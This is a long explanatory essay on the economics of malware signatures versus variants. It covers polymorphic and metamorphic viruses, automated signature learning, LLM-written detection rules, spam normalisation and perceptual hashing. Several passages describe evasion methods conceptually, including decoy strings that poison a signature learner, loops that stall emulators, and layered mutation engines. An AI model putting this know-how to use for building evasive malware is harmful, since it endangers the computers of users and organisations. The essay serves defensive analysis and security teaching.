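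Delivery prices did not obviously fall over the next few years. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) reported prices of $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. These are prices on commercial networks that distribute unwanted software, such as programs that insert ads into web pages, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier malware prices.

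Attackers also have to control the computers they infect and keep their servers online. Schneier's *The Storm Worm* describes how Storm's programmers did this. Each infected computer was linked to only about 25 to 30 others, so nobody could disable the network by shutting down one central server. The internet addresses of the controlling machines changed constantly, and only a small fraction of the infected computers spread the program at any time. This took skilled programmers, who according to Schneier were still working on Storm in October 2007.

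Attackers also had to persuade people to open the new files. The people behind Storm kept writing new emails, including false greeting cards, invitations to watch videos, and an offer of a football program on the opening weekend of the American season. They also had to change the wording often to get past spam filters. Because each email had to interest a person as well as get past a filter, writing them was one of the larger recurring tasks that had not yet been automated.

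## What a new signature costs the defender

The calculations so far use a cost of $200 per signature. In practice, an analyst may spend a day writing one signature, while a program may produce another in seconds. The defender also has to test each signature, deliver it and search for it on every user's computer, and users lose time and money when a signature flags a harmless file.

### From a sample to a protected computer

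The defender first needs a copy of the malicious file. Widespread malware soon reaches an antivirus company through its many customers, but a file made for a single victim may not. Even if the victim sends it in, analysts have to weigh it against malware that affects far more people. *Threat prevalence* (Loeven, 2012) described this as an economic failure as much as a technical one. Loeven, who worked for Silicium Security, wrote that even a business with hundreds of thousands of computers could not change the priorities of an antivirus company with tens of millions of home users. The business might have to make do with a list of hashes of the files it had found itself.

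An analyst or a program then has to work out what the file does. Running it in a sealed test environment can take five minutes or more (Saul, Chia and colleagues, *Trident*, 2026). At five minutes each, 100,000 files a day would keep about 350 test machines busy around the clock. If an analyst then spent an hour on each file, the company would need 12,500 analysts working eight hours a day. No company can pay for that, so programs have to sort the files and pass only a few to analysts.

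Choosing the pattern takes judgement, because an analyst who has only one sample can't tell which parts will change in the next variant. The analyst also has to check the pattern against a large collection of harmless files. If a signature wrongly flags one harmless file in a million, a test on 100,000 harmless files will miss the problem about 90% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, the defender has to test about three million harmless files without a false alarm. The test costs little to run, but the defender has to keep adding new versions of legitimate software to the collection.

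Delivering a signature and scanning for it use little bandwidth and processor time on each computer, but the defender has many computers to protect. Suppose a signature takes up 100 bytes and adds a millionth of a second to the scan of each file. Sending it to 10 million computers transfers one gigabyte. If each computer scans 10,000 files a day, the signature uses about 28 hours of processor time a day across all of them, for as long as it stays on the list. A million such signatures would add a second to the scan of every file, so scanners look for many patterns in one pass instead of searching for each separately.

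Loeven estimated that a company needed from many hours to several days to publish a signature for a new file that few or no products detected. By then, Storm's servers could have replaced the file dozens of times.

### What a false alarm can cost

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. Many Windows XP computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Those without a connection could not download a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

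Suppose a similar mistake disables 100,000 computers, and each takes half an hour to repair at $40 an hour. The repairs cost $2 million. If one signature in 10,000 causes an incident like this, the risk adds an average of $200 per signature, which doubles *S* from $200 to $400. An extra test that costs $50 per signature and prevents half of these incidents would then save $100 per signature, twice what it costs.

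A bad signature can disable computers that were working. Customers pay most of the repair costs, although an antivirus company that keeps making such mistakes will lose customers. Attackers can be less careful, because distributing a broken file only loses them some installations.

### What the counts of signatures and files show

Symantec (2009) announced that it had created more than 1.6 million signatures in 2008, over 60% of all the signatures it had ever made. The exact total was 1,656,227, which is 2.65 times the 2007 total of 624,267. That is an increase of 165%, though some reports call it 265%.

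The 2008 total is about 4,500 signatures a day, or three a minute. If each had taken an analyst one hour, Symantec would have needed about 570 analysts working eight hours every day of the year. It is much more likely that programs produced most of them. A sharp rise in the number of signatures can therefore mean less work per signature as well as more work for the defender overall.

Symantec also reported that the signatures helped it block an average of more than 245 million attempted attacks a month. Over a year, that is nearly 1,800 blocked attempts for each signature it created that year. Even at $200 per signature, the company would have paid about 11 cents per blocked attempt. The cost per attempt blocked by the new signatures would be higher, because signatures from earlier years must have blocked some of the attacks.

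By 2012, according to Loeven, antivirus companies typically received 100,000 or more unique malicious files a day, and some quoted figures of up to 250,000. The vast majority were minor variations of existing malware. He said companies could write between a couple of dozen and several hundred signatures a day. A company that received 100,000 files and wrote 300 signatures would need each signature to catch more than 300 files on average. Loeven's range is far below Symantec's 4,500 a day four years earlier, probably because he meant signatures written by analysts.

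Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to Saul and colleagues. That is 45 times the lower figure from 2012, but the two are not directly comparable because Loeven counted files that companies received, while Microsoft counted files it blocked. Microsoft's products also run on a very large number of computers.

Counts of unique files mostly show how easy variants have become to make. Files that differ by a single byte are counted separately, so the roughly 100 Storm files that shared one decryption routine each added to the total, although one signature could catch them all. The counts also don't measure how many of the files reached a victim or how much of the defender's work was automatic.

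### How a program extracts a signature

Researchers studying network worms have described in detail how a program can write signatures. Early systems looked for one long run of bytes that appeared in many suspicious messages. A worm that encrypts itself differently each time may contain no such run. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) describes a program that instead looks for several short strings and requires a message to contain all or most of them.

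These short strings exist because a worm has to break into its target through a particular flaw, and exploiting that flaw requires certain content in the message. For example, one attack on the Apache web server has to contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and an address that sends the server to the attacker's code. The attacker can vary nearly everything else. Newsome and colleagues examined more than 15 flaws and found that nearly all of them required some fixed content.

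The program, also called Polygraph, works as follows.

1. A separate program sorts network messages into a suspicious pool and a harmless pool. It may put some messages in the wrong one.
2. Polygraph finds every string of at least two bytes that occurs in at least three of the suspicious messages. It ignores fragments, so it drops "TTP" if those letters occur only as part of "HTTP".
3. It combines the strings that the messages share into a signature. The signature can require all the strings in any order, require them in a fixed order, or give each string a score and set a threshold for the total.
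4. If the suspicious pool may contain several worms or some harmless messages, Polygraph groups similar messages before it writes the first two kinds of signature. Each message starts in a group of its own. Polygraph merges the two groups whose joint signature would match the fewest harmless messages, and repeats this until any further merger would cause too many false alarms. It then writes a signature for each group of at least three messages.

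To build a signature with a fixed order, Polygraph has to align the messages, and the longest match is not always the best. The strings "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz" share the scattered letters o, n, e and z, in that order, and the unbroken string "two". Polygraph adds one point for each matching letter and subtracts 0.8 for each gap. The four scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and "two" scores 3, so Polygraph chooses "two". This is sensible because "two" would appear in only about 0.006% of random 1,000-byte messages, compared with about 55% for the scattered letters in the right order.

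Newsome and colleagues tested the method on worms they built from three real attacks. They filled every byte the attacker could vary with random values, which made the worms more variable than the output of the real mutation engines they examined. They then checked the signatures for false alarms on ten days of web traffic from a research laboratory. The results for the Apache attack were as follows:

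| Signature | Share of harmless messages marked | Approximate number out of 125,301 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 115,900 |
| Most distinctive shared string | 0.008% | 10 |
| All shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% | 3 |
| All shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% | 1 |
| Scores and a threshold | 0.008% | 10 |

The longest shared string did so badly because it was "HTTP/1.1" followed by a line break, which nearly every web request contains. None of the five signatures missed any new variants. For an attack on the servers that look up internet addresses, the two kinds of signature that required all the shared strings caused no false alarms in a million messages.

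Polygraph needed only three samples to make signatures that caught new variants. Signatures made from two samples missed every new variant, because two random messages often share short strings by chance and the program treated those strings as essential. With 100 samples of one worm, an ordinary desktop computer of the time produced each kind of signature in under ten seconds. Grouping the samples took longer, but less than ten minutes for 25 samples. Grouping also kept Polygraph from missing variants when the pool held ten harmless messages for every worm message.

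Writing such a signature by hand typically took hours or days, so automation helped the defender here. However, the result depends on the flaw that the worm exploits. An ordinary virus runs as a program on the victim's computer and doesn't have to match the format that a vulnerable server expects, so its author can disguise many more of its bytes. A program like Polygraph then has less to find.

### Samples made to mislead the program

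An attacker who knows how the program learns can give it misleading samples. In *Polygraph*, Newsome and colleagues warned of worms that carry useless strings for a while and then drop them. They studied the problem in more detail a year later.

Suppose an attacker puts 400 useless strings into every copy of a worm. Polygraph finds them in every sample and generates a signature that requires all 400. The attacker then leaves out one string, and every new copy gets past the signature. Each time Polygraph is given one of the new copies and corrects its signature, the attacker can leave out another string, for 400 rounds in all.

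Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, estimated the damage with a model of a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses that the defender monitors. The worm contacts addresses at random and infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines for each sample the defender collects. If the defender needs five samples, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%. With the 400 useless strings, it infects 330,000, or 33%. They assumed that the defender delivers every correction instantly, so a real attack could do more damage.

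The attacker doesn't need to know when a new signature comes out. In a simpler version of the attack, each copy includes each useless string with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about *α* × *pˢ* of the *α* useless strings have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature requires all of them. A new copy contains them all with probability *p* raised to the number of required strings. With 400 useless strings and *p* = 0.995, the signature misses 85% of new copies after 10 samples, 52% after 200 and 15% after 500. With *p* = 0.999, the worm in the model infected 305,000 machines.

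These tricks require almost nothing extra from the attacker per copy. In the attack that Newsome and colleagues used for their test, the message already needed 800 bytes of filler, enough for 400 two-byte strings.

Signatures that add up scores resist this method because Polygraph sets their threshold mainly from harmless traffic, but they have a different weakness. The attacker can pick strings that usually occur together in one uncommon type of harmless request, perhaps 5% of the traffic, and include a few of them in each copy of the worm. Polygraph then gives those strings high scores. Harmless requests that contain all of them can score higher than the worm, so whatever the threshold, the defender has to block those requests or let every copy of the worm through.

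As one remedy, Newsome and colleagues proposed analysing what each string does when the server processes it. A program that identifies which strings make the attack work can ignore the decoys. However, it has to do more work on each sample, so a signature again takes more resources to produce.

### The limits on learning from an attacker's samples

Venkataraman and colleagues proved that such decoys can force a program to make at least a certain number of mistakes. That minimum was 66 in the earlier example of 10 fixed strings with 100 candidates each.

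Suppose the program is looking for a single string among 100 candidates and receives a message that contains 50 of them. It may be wrong whether it calls the message malicious or harmless, and in the worst case it makes a mistake that rules out only half of the candidates. Getting from 100 candidates to one takes between six and seven halvings, and the attacker can repeat this for each of the ten strings.

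A well-designed program can come close to this minimum. Venkataraman and colleagues point to an existing learning method, Winnow, which can keep the number of mistakes to *n*(log *r* + log *n*) for *n* strings with *r* candidates each, or about 100 in the example.

A defender who tolerates a few mistakes of each kind also does better than one who insists on avoiding one kind. A program that may never raise a false alarm must have at least 990 misses, but this minimum falls to 495 if it may raise about five false alarms. A program that may never miss must raise at least about 10²⁰ false alarms, and allowing about four misses reduces that minimum to 9,999.

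The program may never find the right signature if the attacker can change the real strings, or if the program does not learn the correct answer after each mistake. This is less of a problem with a worm that depends on one flaw than with malware in general.

The proof shows that automation has limits, but not that it favours only the attacker. An analyst who learns from the same misleading samples also has to correct mistakes, and does so more slowly. If a program takes one minute to make each of the 66 corrections, the mistakes last for a little over an hour, compared with 11 days if a person takes four hours for each.

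### Detection rules written by language models

Language models can now write the kind of detection rules that analysts write. A detection rule is a signature that can combine several conditions, such as a program copying itself into a system folder and setting itself to start with Windows.

Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 4,307 malicious programs had done in a sealed test environment. The model picked out suspicious actions and wrote 13,998 rules. A program then discarded any rule that contained a syntax error, failed too often, took more than five minutes to run, did not match the malware it came from, or matched any of 7,006 harmless programs. This left 8,648 rules, about 62%. No analyst reviewed the rules one by one, although experts had labelled the original malware.

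The test on harmless programs was essential. One discarded rule looked for programs that changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Gemini had labeled this behavior suspicious, but 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs did it too. When Saul and colleagues used Gemini to classify 1,000 programs directly, it detected 96.2% of the malicious ones but also marked 8.8% of the harmless ones as malicious.

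On programs from the following 12 months, the surviving rules caught 94.2% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1.6% of harmless programs, even though none of them had raised one in the earlier test. With so many rules, rare mistakes add up. Saul and colleagues sorted the rules into 2,396 groups that looked for similar behaviour. If each group flagged just one harmless program in 150,000, and no two groups flagged the same one, together they would flag 1.6%. A test on 7,006 programs would rarely reveal a mistake that rare.

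A false alarm rate of 1.6% means 160 alarms for every 10,000 harmless programs, which is far too many for most users. The full Trident system combines the rules with a conventional classifier and queries Gemini when the two disagree. It caught 96.4% of the malware and flagged only 0.03% of harmless programs, or three in 10,000.

The rules also kept catching malware at about the same rate for most of the year without updates, while the conventional classifier became noticeably worse towards the end. A defender whose rules last longer has to write fewer new ones.

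Most of this evidence comes from malware from 2019 and 2020, which may have been in Gemini's training data. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with malware from 2026, and the new rules caught 93.9% of 589 test programs. They had no new harmless programs, so they could not measure how often these rules would raise false alarms on current software. Trident also has to run each program before classifying it, and the rules mostly missed programs that crashed or seemed to have detected the test environment.

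False alarms were a more serious problem for RuleLLM, the tool described in *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025). Packages are bundles of code that programmers download and build into their own software. RuleLLM wrote 763 rules from 1,633 malicious packages. The rules caught 91.8% of the malicious packages, and 85.2% of the packages they flagged were malicious. The comparison set contained 500 widely used harmless packages. If both percentages refer to the full set of malicious and harmless packages, the rules flagged about 260 harmless ones, or roughly half. A company could not use rules like these to block packages automatically, so people would have to check many of the alarms.

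Some companies have a person check each rule before using it. ADÉ, a system built by the email security company Sublime Security, starts from one malicious email, writes a rule, tests it on past emails and revises it, and a human reviewer must then approve the rule. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared ADÉ with the company's own analysts. They removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's reference material, gave ADÉ an email that the rule had caught, and asked it to write its own rule.

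According to Sublime Security's *More than plausible nonsense*, human-written rules generally caught more malicious emails, while ADÉ's rules often raised almost no false alarms. The company attributes this to ADÉ working from a single email, while its analysts knew about many related attacks. A narrow rule is safer to install but leaves more variants for the next rule to catch. The company was evaluating its own product, and Sublime's rules normally send an email for further checks instead of blocking it.

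Bertiger and colleagues also measured the cost of getting a rule that runs at all. They divided the cost of one attempt by the share of attempts that succeed. This is the same calculation as the attacker's cost per escape, *m*/(1 − *q*). If an attempt costs 20 cents and half of attempts produce a valid rule, each valid rule costs 40 cents on average. At that price, having the model write the rule is a very small part of the total cost, and testing and review make up most of the rest.

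Language models did less well when they had to do more of an analyst's job. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks based on published reports of attacks. Each model had to find the relevant report, search the logs of a simulated attack for traces of it, and write a rule that picked out the attack from ordinary activity. The best configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. Rule quality made up 65% of the score, and working steps made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 57% of the available points for rule quality, so a security team would still have had to check and correct much of its work.

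Human review therefore sets a lower limit on *S* for any defender who can't tolerate many false alarms. If a model writes a rule for almost nothing and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on it, the rule costs about $10 instead of $200. If a variant still costs the attacker $0.50, the break-even coverage falls from 99.75% to 95%, which is much easier to reach. But if the attacker also uses a language model and cuts the cost of a variant to $0.05, the break-even coverage rises again to 99.5%.

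## How many variants one signature can catch

Antivirus companies never made signatures easier to produce than variants, because a polymorphic virus engine could generate variants with almost no effort. They kept up by finding signatures that caught nearly every variant an engine could produce.

One signature can catch many variants because every variant still has to work. A virus must at some point become code that infects programs, and a spam email must make sense to its reader. The variants therefore have some features in common. The defender has to find one that harmless files don't share and be able to check for it quickly.

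### Recognising the engine instead of the virus

Many scanners could not find Pogue, the first virus built with Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine, which appeared in January 1992, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, then found that he could detect viruses built with the engine by looking for signs of the engine instead of the particular virus. Alan Solomon, a British researcher who had also worked out the engine's code, told the newspaper that the engine was "not a threat", though he called the existence of polymorphic viruses "a major pain".

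Early detection was incomplete. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. They note that a 10% miss rate can grow to 100% on a single computer. This can happen if the user replaces every file the scanner reports with a clean backup, and the surviving copies of the virus then infect those files again. The scanner has a 10% chance of missing each new infection, and files with missed infections are never replaced. After ten rounds, about 65% of the files carry an infection that the scanner can't detect, and after 44 rounds 99% do.

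Some companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult engine. According to Nachenberg, these programs examined the instructions at a file's entry point and reported an infection if they resembled the engine's output. One program could cover a whole engine, but a trained researcher had to analyse the virus thoroughly and do a lot of programming. The programs also slowed the scanner and often raised false alarms, because some engines' decryption routines looked much like legitimate code.

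Other engines were easier to detect. Ször and Ferrie found that many did not use their randomness well, and that a single string with wildcards sometimes detected every copy. There were also surprisingly few good engines for other virus writers to use, so researchers kept seeing the same ones.

### Letting the virus decrypt itself

By the mid-1990s, several antivirus companies were using an invariant that most polymorphic viruses shared. Whatever the decryption routine looks like, running it has to produce the same virus body. Nachenberg described a method based on this, called generic decryption:

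1. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor and memory. Nothing that the file does there affects the real computer.
2. The emulator carries out the file's instructions, starting at the entry point. In an infected file, these soon lead to the virus's decryption routine, which unscrambles the body in the imitation memory.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of that memory that the program has changed, using ordinary signatures.
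4. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If none does, a control module decides whether to continue or give up.

In the invented example, one infected file contains RA8-DPQZ-BMM and another contains SB9-EQRA-CNN. Both decrypt to QZ7-COPY-ALL inside the emulator, so the original signature catches both, along with copies that use any other key or decryption routine. False alarms also become rarer, because the scanner no longer has to rely on whether a decryption routine looks suspicious.

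Nachenberg wrote that a researcher could now update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. If a virus writer spends eight 40-hour weeks on an engine and the researcher spends two hours on the signature, the virus writer has worked 160 times as long. The engine can still produce billions of variants with no further work, but the signature detects them all. The antivirus company also has to build and maintain the emulator, but it can use the same emulator against every polymorphic virus it encounters.

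Deciding when to stop emulating a program was the hardest part of the design. Nachenberg estimated that a scanner would catch almost all polymorphic viruses if it emulated each program for five minutes, but a computer with 10,000 programs would then need about 35 days for one scan. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, a virus could get past it by starting with instructions that do nothing. He compared the problem to telling whether a program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no program can always do. Antivirus researchers had not agreed on a stopping rule, and each product used its own.

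Win95/Bistro, a virus that appeared in 2000, exploited this weakness. It could insert a block of useless code that kept an emulator busy for millions of steps before the virus did anything. In *Solving the metamorphic puzzle*, Fiñones and Fernandez (2006) describe an emulator that recognises such loops and skips them, by checking which instructions repeat and whether they write anything to memory. They warn that this can cause false alarms.

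Nachenberg also conceded that an emulator that imitates one processor may incorrectly run code written for an older one, so a virus that relies on the older processor's instructions could get past the scanner and still spread on old machines. Emulating each file 20 times, once for every major type of processor, would make the scanner too slow to use. Researchers could write special detection programs for a few such viruses, but not for a large number. He admitted that the method could not detect some whole classes of polymorphic virus, and that these might be no harder to write than the existing ones.

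An emulator also can't reproduce everything outside the computer. Ször and Ferrie mention ACG, a DOS virus that often copied itself only on certain days, and W32/Magistr, which infected files only when it had an internet connection. A virus could look up an obscure web address and wait for the right answer, which the emulator would have to guess.

Despite these gaps, defenders mostly kept up with polymorphic viruses. Ször and Ferrie later wrote that specialists considered most of these viruses "boring" and that most products handled them relatively easily. Those products had an emulator or some other way to undo the encryption.

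### Misspelled words and altered videos

Spam filters can use a similar method on language. Suppose a filter blocks the word "casino". A spammer can write each letter in several ways that a reader will still recognise:

| Letter | Possible forms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| c | c, C, ( | 3 |
| a | a, A, @, 4 | 4 |
| s | s, S, $, 5 | 4 |
| i | i, I, 1, !, í | 5 |
| n | n, N | 2 |
| o | o, O, 0 | 3 |

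This gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 spellings. The spammer can also leave each of the five gaps between letters empty or fill it with a space, full stop, hyphen or apostrophe. That multiplies the total by 5⁵ (3,125), giving 4.5 million spellings.

A filter that stored each spelling separately would need 4.5 million entries. A filter can instead convert the text to a standard form before looking for keywords, a step called normalisation. This step changes capitals to small letters, replaces each look-alike symbol with the letter it stands for, and deletes the separators. All 4.5 million spellings then become "casino", so one keyword catches them.

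The same rules turn "Monica's in Oslo" into "monicasinoslo", which also contains "casino". The filter could avoid this false alarm by deleting separators only when there is one between every pair of adjacent letters, as in "c-a-s-i-n-o", but then it would miss "cas-ino". Under this narrower rule, the filter matches 1,476,000 of the spellings, or about a third, and a spammer who picks a spelling at random usually gets through on the first or second try. Neither rule catches "kasino" until someone adds another replacement, and neither catches an email that describes a casino without using the word.

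For pictures, the equivalent method is perceptual hashing. An exact hash changes completely if someone saves the picture at a lower quality. A perceptual hash is a short number calculated from what the picture looks like. In one simple version, a program shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each other square. Resizing the picture or slightly changing its colours alters few of these 64 digits, so the program can treat two pictures as copies if, for example, no more than 10 digits differ.

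A higher threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more chance matches. Two random strings of 64 binary digits differ in 10 places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, and in 16 or fewer about once in 26,000. A website that compared 100 million uploads a day with a single banned picture would get about one chance match a day at a threshold of 10 and nearly 3,900 at a threshold of 16. Real pictures resemble each other more than random digits do, so the true numbers would be higher.

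Facebook had to use this kind of matching at very short notice in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on the site. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during the upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or 20%, therefore reached the site before Facebook removed them.

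Facebook also counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. With 1.5 million copies, that is an average of nearly 1,900 per version, so most people were probably sharing an existing version instead of making their own. One new hash could stop a large number of uploads. Some versions were harder to match, such as recordings of a screen playing the video, so Facebook added other methods, including one that used the sound, which can stay the same when the picture is altered.

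### Viruses with no fixed body

Generic decryption works only if the virus has a fixed body to find. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body at each infection and needs no decryption routine, so a scanner may never be able to find the same bytes in two copies.

The simplest metamorphic viruses left much of their code unchanged from copy to copy. Win95/Regswap, from 1998, used the same instructions in every copy but changed the registers they worked on. In many of these instructions, half of a byte identifies the operation and the other half identifies the register. A signature with half-byte wildcards could therefore ignore the registers and match the rest, according to Ször and Ferrie.

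Win95/Zperm, a virus from 2000, inserted jumps and useless instructions at random places, removed old ones, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could detect it in a file or in memory. An analyst could easily have chosen a bad signature for Win32/Evol, another virus from that year. Some of its distinctive values changed only after the first few generations, so a string based on them would have caught early samples but missed everything after the third generation.

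Defenders responded by normalising code, much as a spam filter normalises spelling. For viruses that rearrange their parts, Fiñones and Fernandez describe a program that follows the jumps and writes down the instructions in the order the computer would execute them. This would turn all 40,320 versions of the BadBoy virus back into one.

The next step replaces instructions with simpler equivalents. For example, the program rewrites different ways of setting a register to zero as the same instruction. It also combines pairs of instructions. Storing a number temporarily and then loading it into a register, for instance, becomes one instruction that loads the number directly.

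Etap is a virus that replaces its instructions with longer equivalents at each infection. It would grow without limit if it did not first shrink its code, so it carries rules for simplifying instructions. Fiñones and Fernandez describe how a scanner that applies similar rules can recover something close to the original virus. In one pair of samples that look completely different, simplifying the code reveals that both build the name of a Windows file, kernel32.dll, and pass it to the same system function.

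This gives very high coverage, but the signature again takes a lot of work to write. Fiñones and Fernandez considered code transformation the perfect solution for Etap but very hard to implement. Searching for simple strings or watching the virus's behaviour took less work but could miss copies and raise false alarms. Ször and Ferrie added that some scanners could not receive a new detection method through an ordinary signature update, so users might have to wait weeks or months for a new version of the product.

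A file infected with the encrypted form of Win95/Zmist has a data section that takes up at least 32 kilobytes more in memory than on disk. A scanner can check this quickly, but compressed programs often have the same feature, and many of them are harmless. Ször and Ferrie warned that shortcuts like this often produced an unacceptable number of false alarms.

Metamorphism also made things harder for attackers. Ször and Ferrie called Zmist one of the most complex viruses ever written. It took apart the program it was infecting, inserted its own code among the program's instructions and put everything back together, which required 32 megabytes of memory. Zmist was very hard to find, but because it inserted its code at a random position, the infected program sometimes never reached that code and the virus did not run.

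### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Cohen proved that no virus detector can be perfect, and stated that this limit holds whether the detector examines a program beforehand or watches it run. Using an emulator therefore doesn't avoid the limit.

The proof rules out a detector that is never wrong about any program. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, which gives the same argument, describes the impossible task as "precise determination of a virus by its appearance". The proof does not establish how often a good detector has to be wrong. A detector that failed only on programs written to contradict it would be consistent with the proof and still protect almost everyone. Evans (2017) makes a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless".

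Spinellis, a computer scientist at the Athens University of Economics and Business, studied a narrower problem in 2003. Scanners usually look for viruses that someone has already analysed, so he asked how hard it is to recognise every descendant of one known virus of limited length. He proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method that is always correct would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

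Spinellis's proof uses one of these problems, satisfiability, which is to decide whether any combination of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. He described a virus that contains such a formula, a counter that starts at zero, and a flag that starts as false. Each generation reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables, tests the formula with them, and adds one to the counter. If the formula is true in any generation, the virus sets the flag to true and never resets it.

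For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the generations go as follows:

| Counter | x₁ | x₀ | Formula | Flag passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations, the virus has tried every combination of values for the formula's variables. Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with the same formula, a counter of 4 and a flag set to true descends from the original virus. The program does only if some combination made the formula true. A detector that always answered correctly and quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. With 100 variables, running the virus to check would take 2¹⁰⁰ generations.

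Spinellis explained why this matters less in practice. A scanner could report every program that contains the virus's copying code, whatever the values of its counter and flag. It would sometimes wrongly report programs that look like descendants but could never have arisen from the original. Hardly any user would object, since harmless software would not contain that code. This detector is fast, with a running time proportional to the length of the file.

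He left open whether metamorphic viruses could force scanners to use patterns so loose that they would either flag many legitimate files or miss real infections. For example, he said an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. If the bytes were random, the pattern would appear about four times. The answer depends on how much the variants from real generators have in common, which can't be determined by a proof about all possible viruses.

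### Measuring what engines leave unchanged

Song, Locasto and colleagues measured the output of six engines in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007). Shellcode is machine code that an attacker sends to a program with a security flaw so that the program will execute it. As with a polymorphic virus, each engine encrypts most of the shellcode and writes a new decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long. They focused on the decoder because it must stay readable to the computer.

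They used each engine to encode the same shellcode 10,000 times. They then scored the engine on how widely the bytes varied and how different any two decoders were, and deducted points for bytes that never changed. Completely random bytes scored 1. *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009), a longer version of the study, revised the scores slightly. ADMmutate scored 0.96, close to random, and CLET scored 0.69. Two engines from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security flaws, scored 0.10 or less because they left large fixed blocks in every decoder.

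CLET scored fairly high for variety, but every decoder it produced contained the same nine-byte string, so one signature could catch them all. ADMmutate left only four fixed bytes, which Song and colleagues considered too few for a signature. On a connection carrying a gigabit of random data per second, a given four-byte string would appear by chance about every 34 seconds, while a given nine-byte string would take over a million years.

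An attacker could remove CLET's weakness without much work. Song and colleagues used CLET to encrypt the shellcode and then used ADMmutate to hide CLET's decoder, which also hid the nine-byte string. They confirmed that the resulting code still worked. The combined engine kept CLET's ability to make an attack resemble normal traffic.

To see how varied decoder code could become, Song and colleagues searched for ten-byte programs that modify nearby memory, as a decoder does. The search repeatedly altered and combined known examples and kept those that worked. After several weeks, it had found about two million programs, with no sign that it was close to finding them all. Their bytes were spread almost evenly over the possible values. The researchers estimated that covering 30-byte decoders would take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures, and concluded that modelling this kind of code was likely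 intractable.

That estimate is the number of all possible 30-byte strings. It assumes that working decoders could be almost anywhere among them and that each signature catches only one. The search doesn't provide enough evidence for this. Its two million examples are about one in 600 million billion of the possible ten-byte strings, and their wide spread does not show that they fill the space. A full decoder also must do more than the short programs in the search, so it has fewer possible forms.

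The study also covers only one part of the attack. Newsome and colleagues' Polygraph found its fixed strings in the part of the message that exploits the server's flaw, and an engine can't vary that part freely. An emulator can run a decoder without a signature for it. Song and colleagues discussed such alternatives and said their results were not a call to abandon signatures immediately.

Their strongest practical argument is that broader detection could raise too many false alarms. A looser pattern or statistical model would cover more decoders, but decoders can look much like ordinary data. In the 2009 study they argued that even a 0.1% false alarm rate could be unusable on a fast network, because it would mean hundreds of alerts per second. They expected signatures to work in the short term but not to generalise to future attacks, and suggested that defenders describe normal traffic instead.

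### Behaviour and reputation

Signatures can catch more files than exact matching does, even among files that antivirus products have already missed. SecurityWeek's *Getting a Handle on the Scale of Modern Malware* examined more than 26,000 malicious files from company networks that several antivirus products had all missed. The files looked unique by their hashes, but more than 40% of them, over 10,000 files, shared features in the header or body that a scanner could use to block them. The column does not give the number of signatures needed, so we can't work out how many files each one would catch.

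Thirty per cent of the samples also used custom or unknown kinds of network traffic to communicate with their operators. Large criminal campaigns relied on newly registered web addresses. The author argued that attackers change such behaviour much more slowly than they change files. A behaviour-based detector can work without examining a file's bytes, for example by checking whether a program has just encrypted hundreds of documents.

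In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the things a defender can look for by how hard they are for an attacker to change. He called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain.

| What the defender detects | Bianco's description of the change |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Trivial |
| Internet addresses | Easy |
| Domain names | Simple |
| Traces left on a computer or network | Annoying |
| The attacker's tools | Challenging |
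| The attacker's methods, such as how they steal passwords | Tough |

A defender who moves down this table makes each escape harder. If a company blocks a file's hash, the attacker can repack the file in a moment. If the company reliably detects the way an attacker steals passwords, the attacker has to learn or develop another method. The ranking is Bianco's judgement, not a measurement, and automation can change it. For example, Storm's controlling machines changed their internet addresses constantly and automatically.

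Behaviour is also harder to judge than a file hash. A backup program reads thousands of documents, and a company's technicians may control computers remotely with the same tools that attackers use. A detector that waits for a program to act suspiciously may allow some damage before it responds. Ször and Ferrie noted that behaviour blocking and integrity checking never became as popular as scanning.

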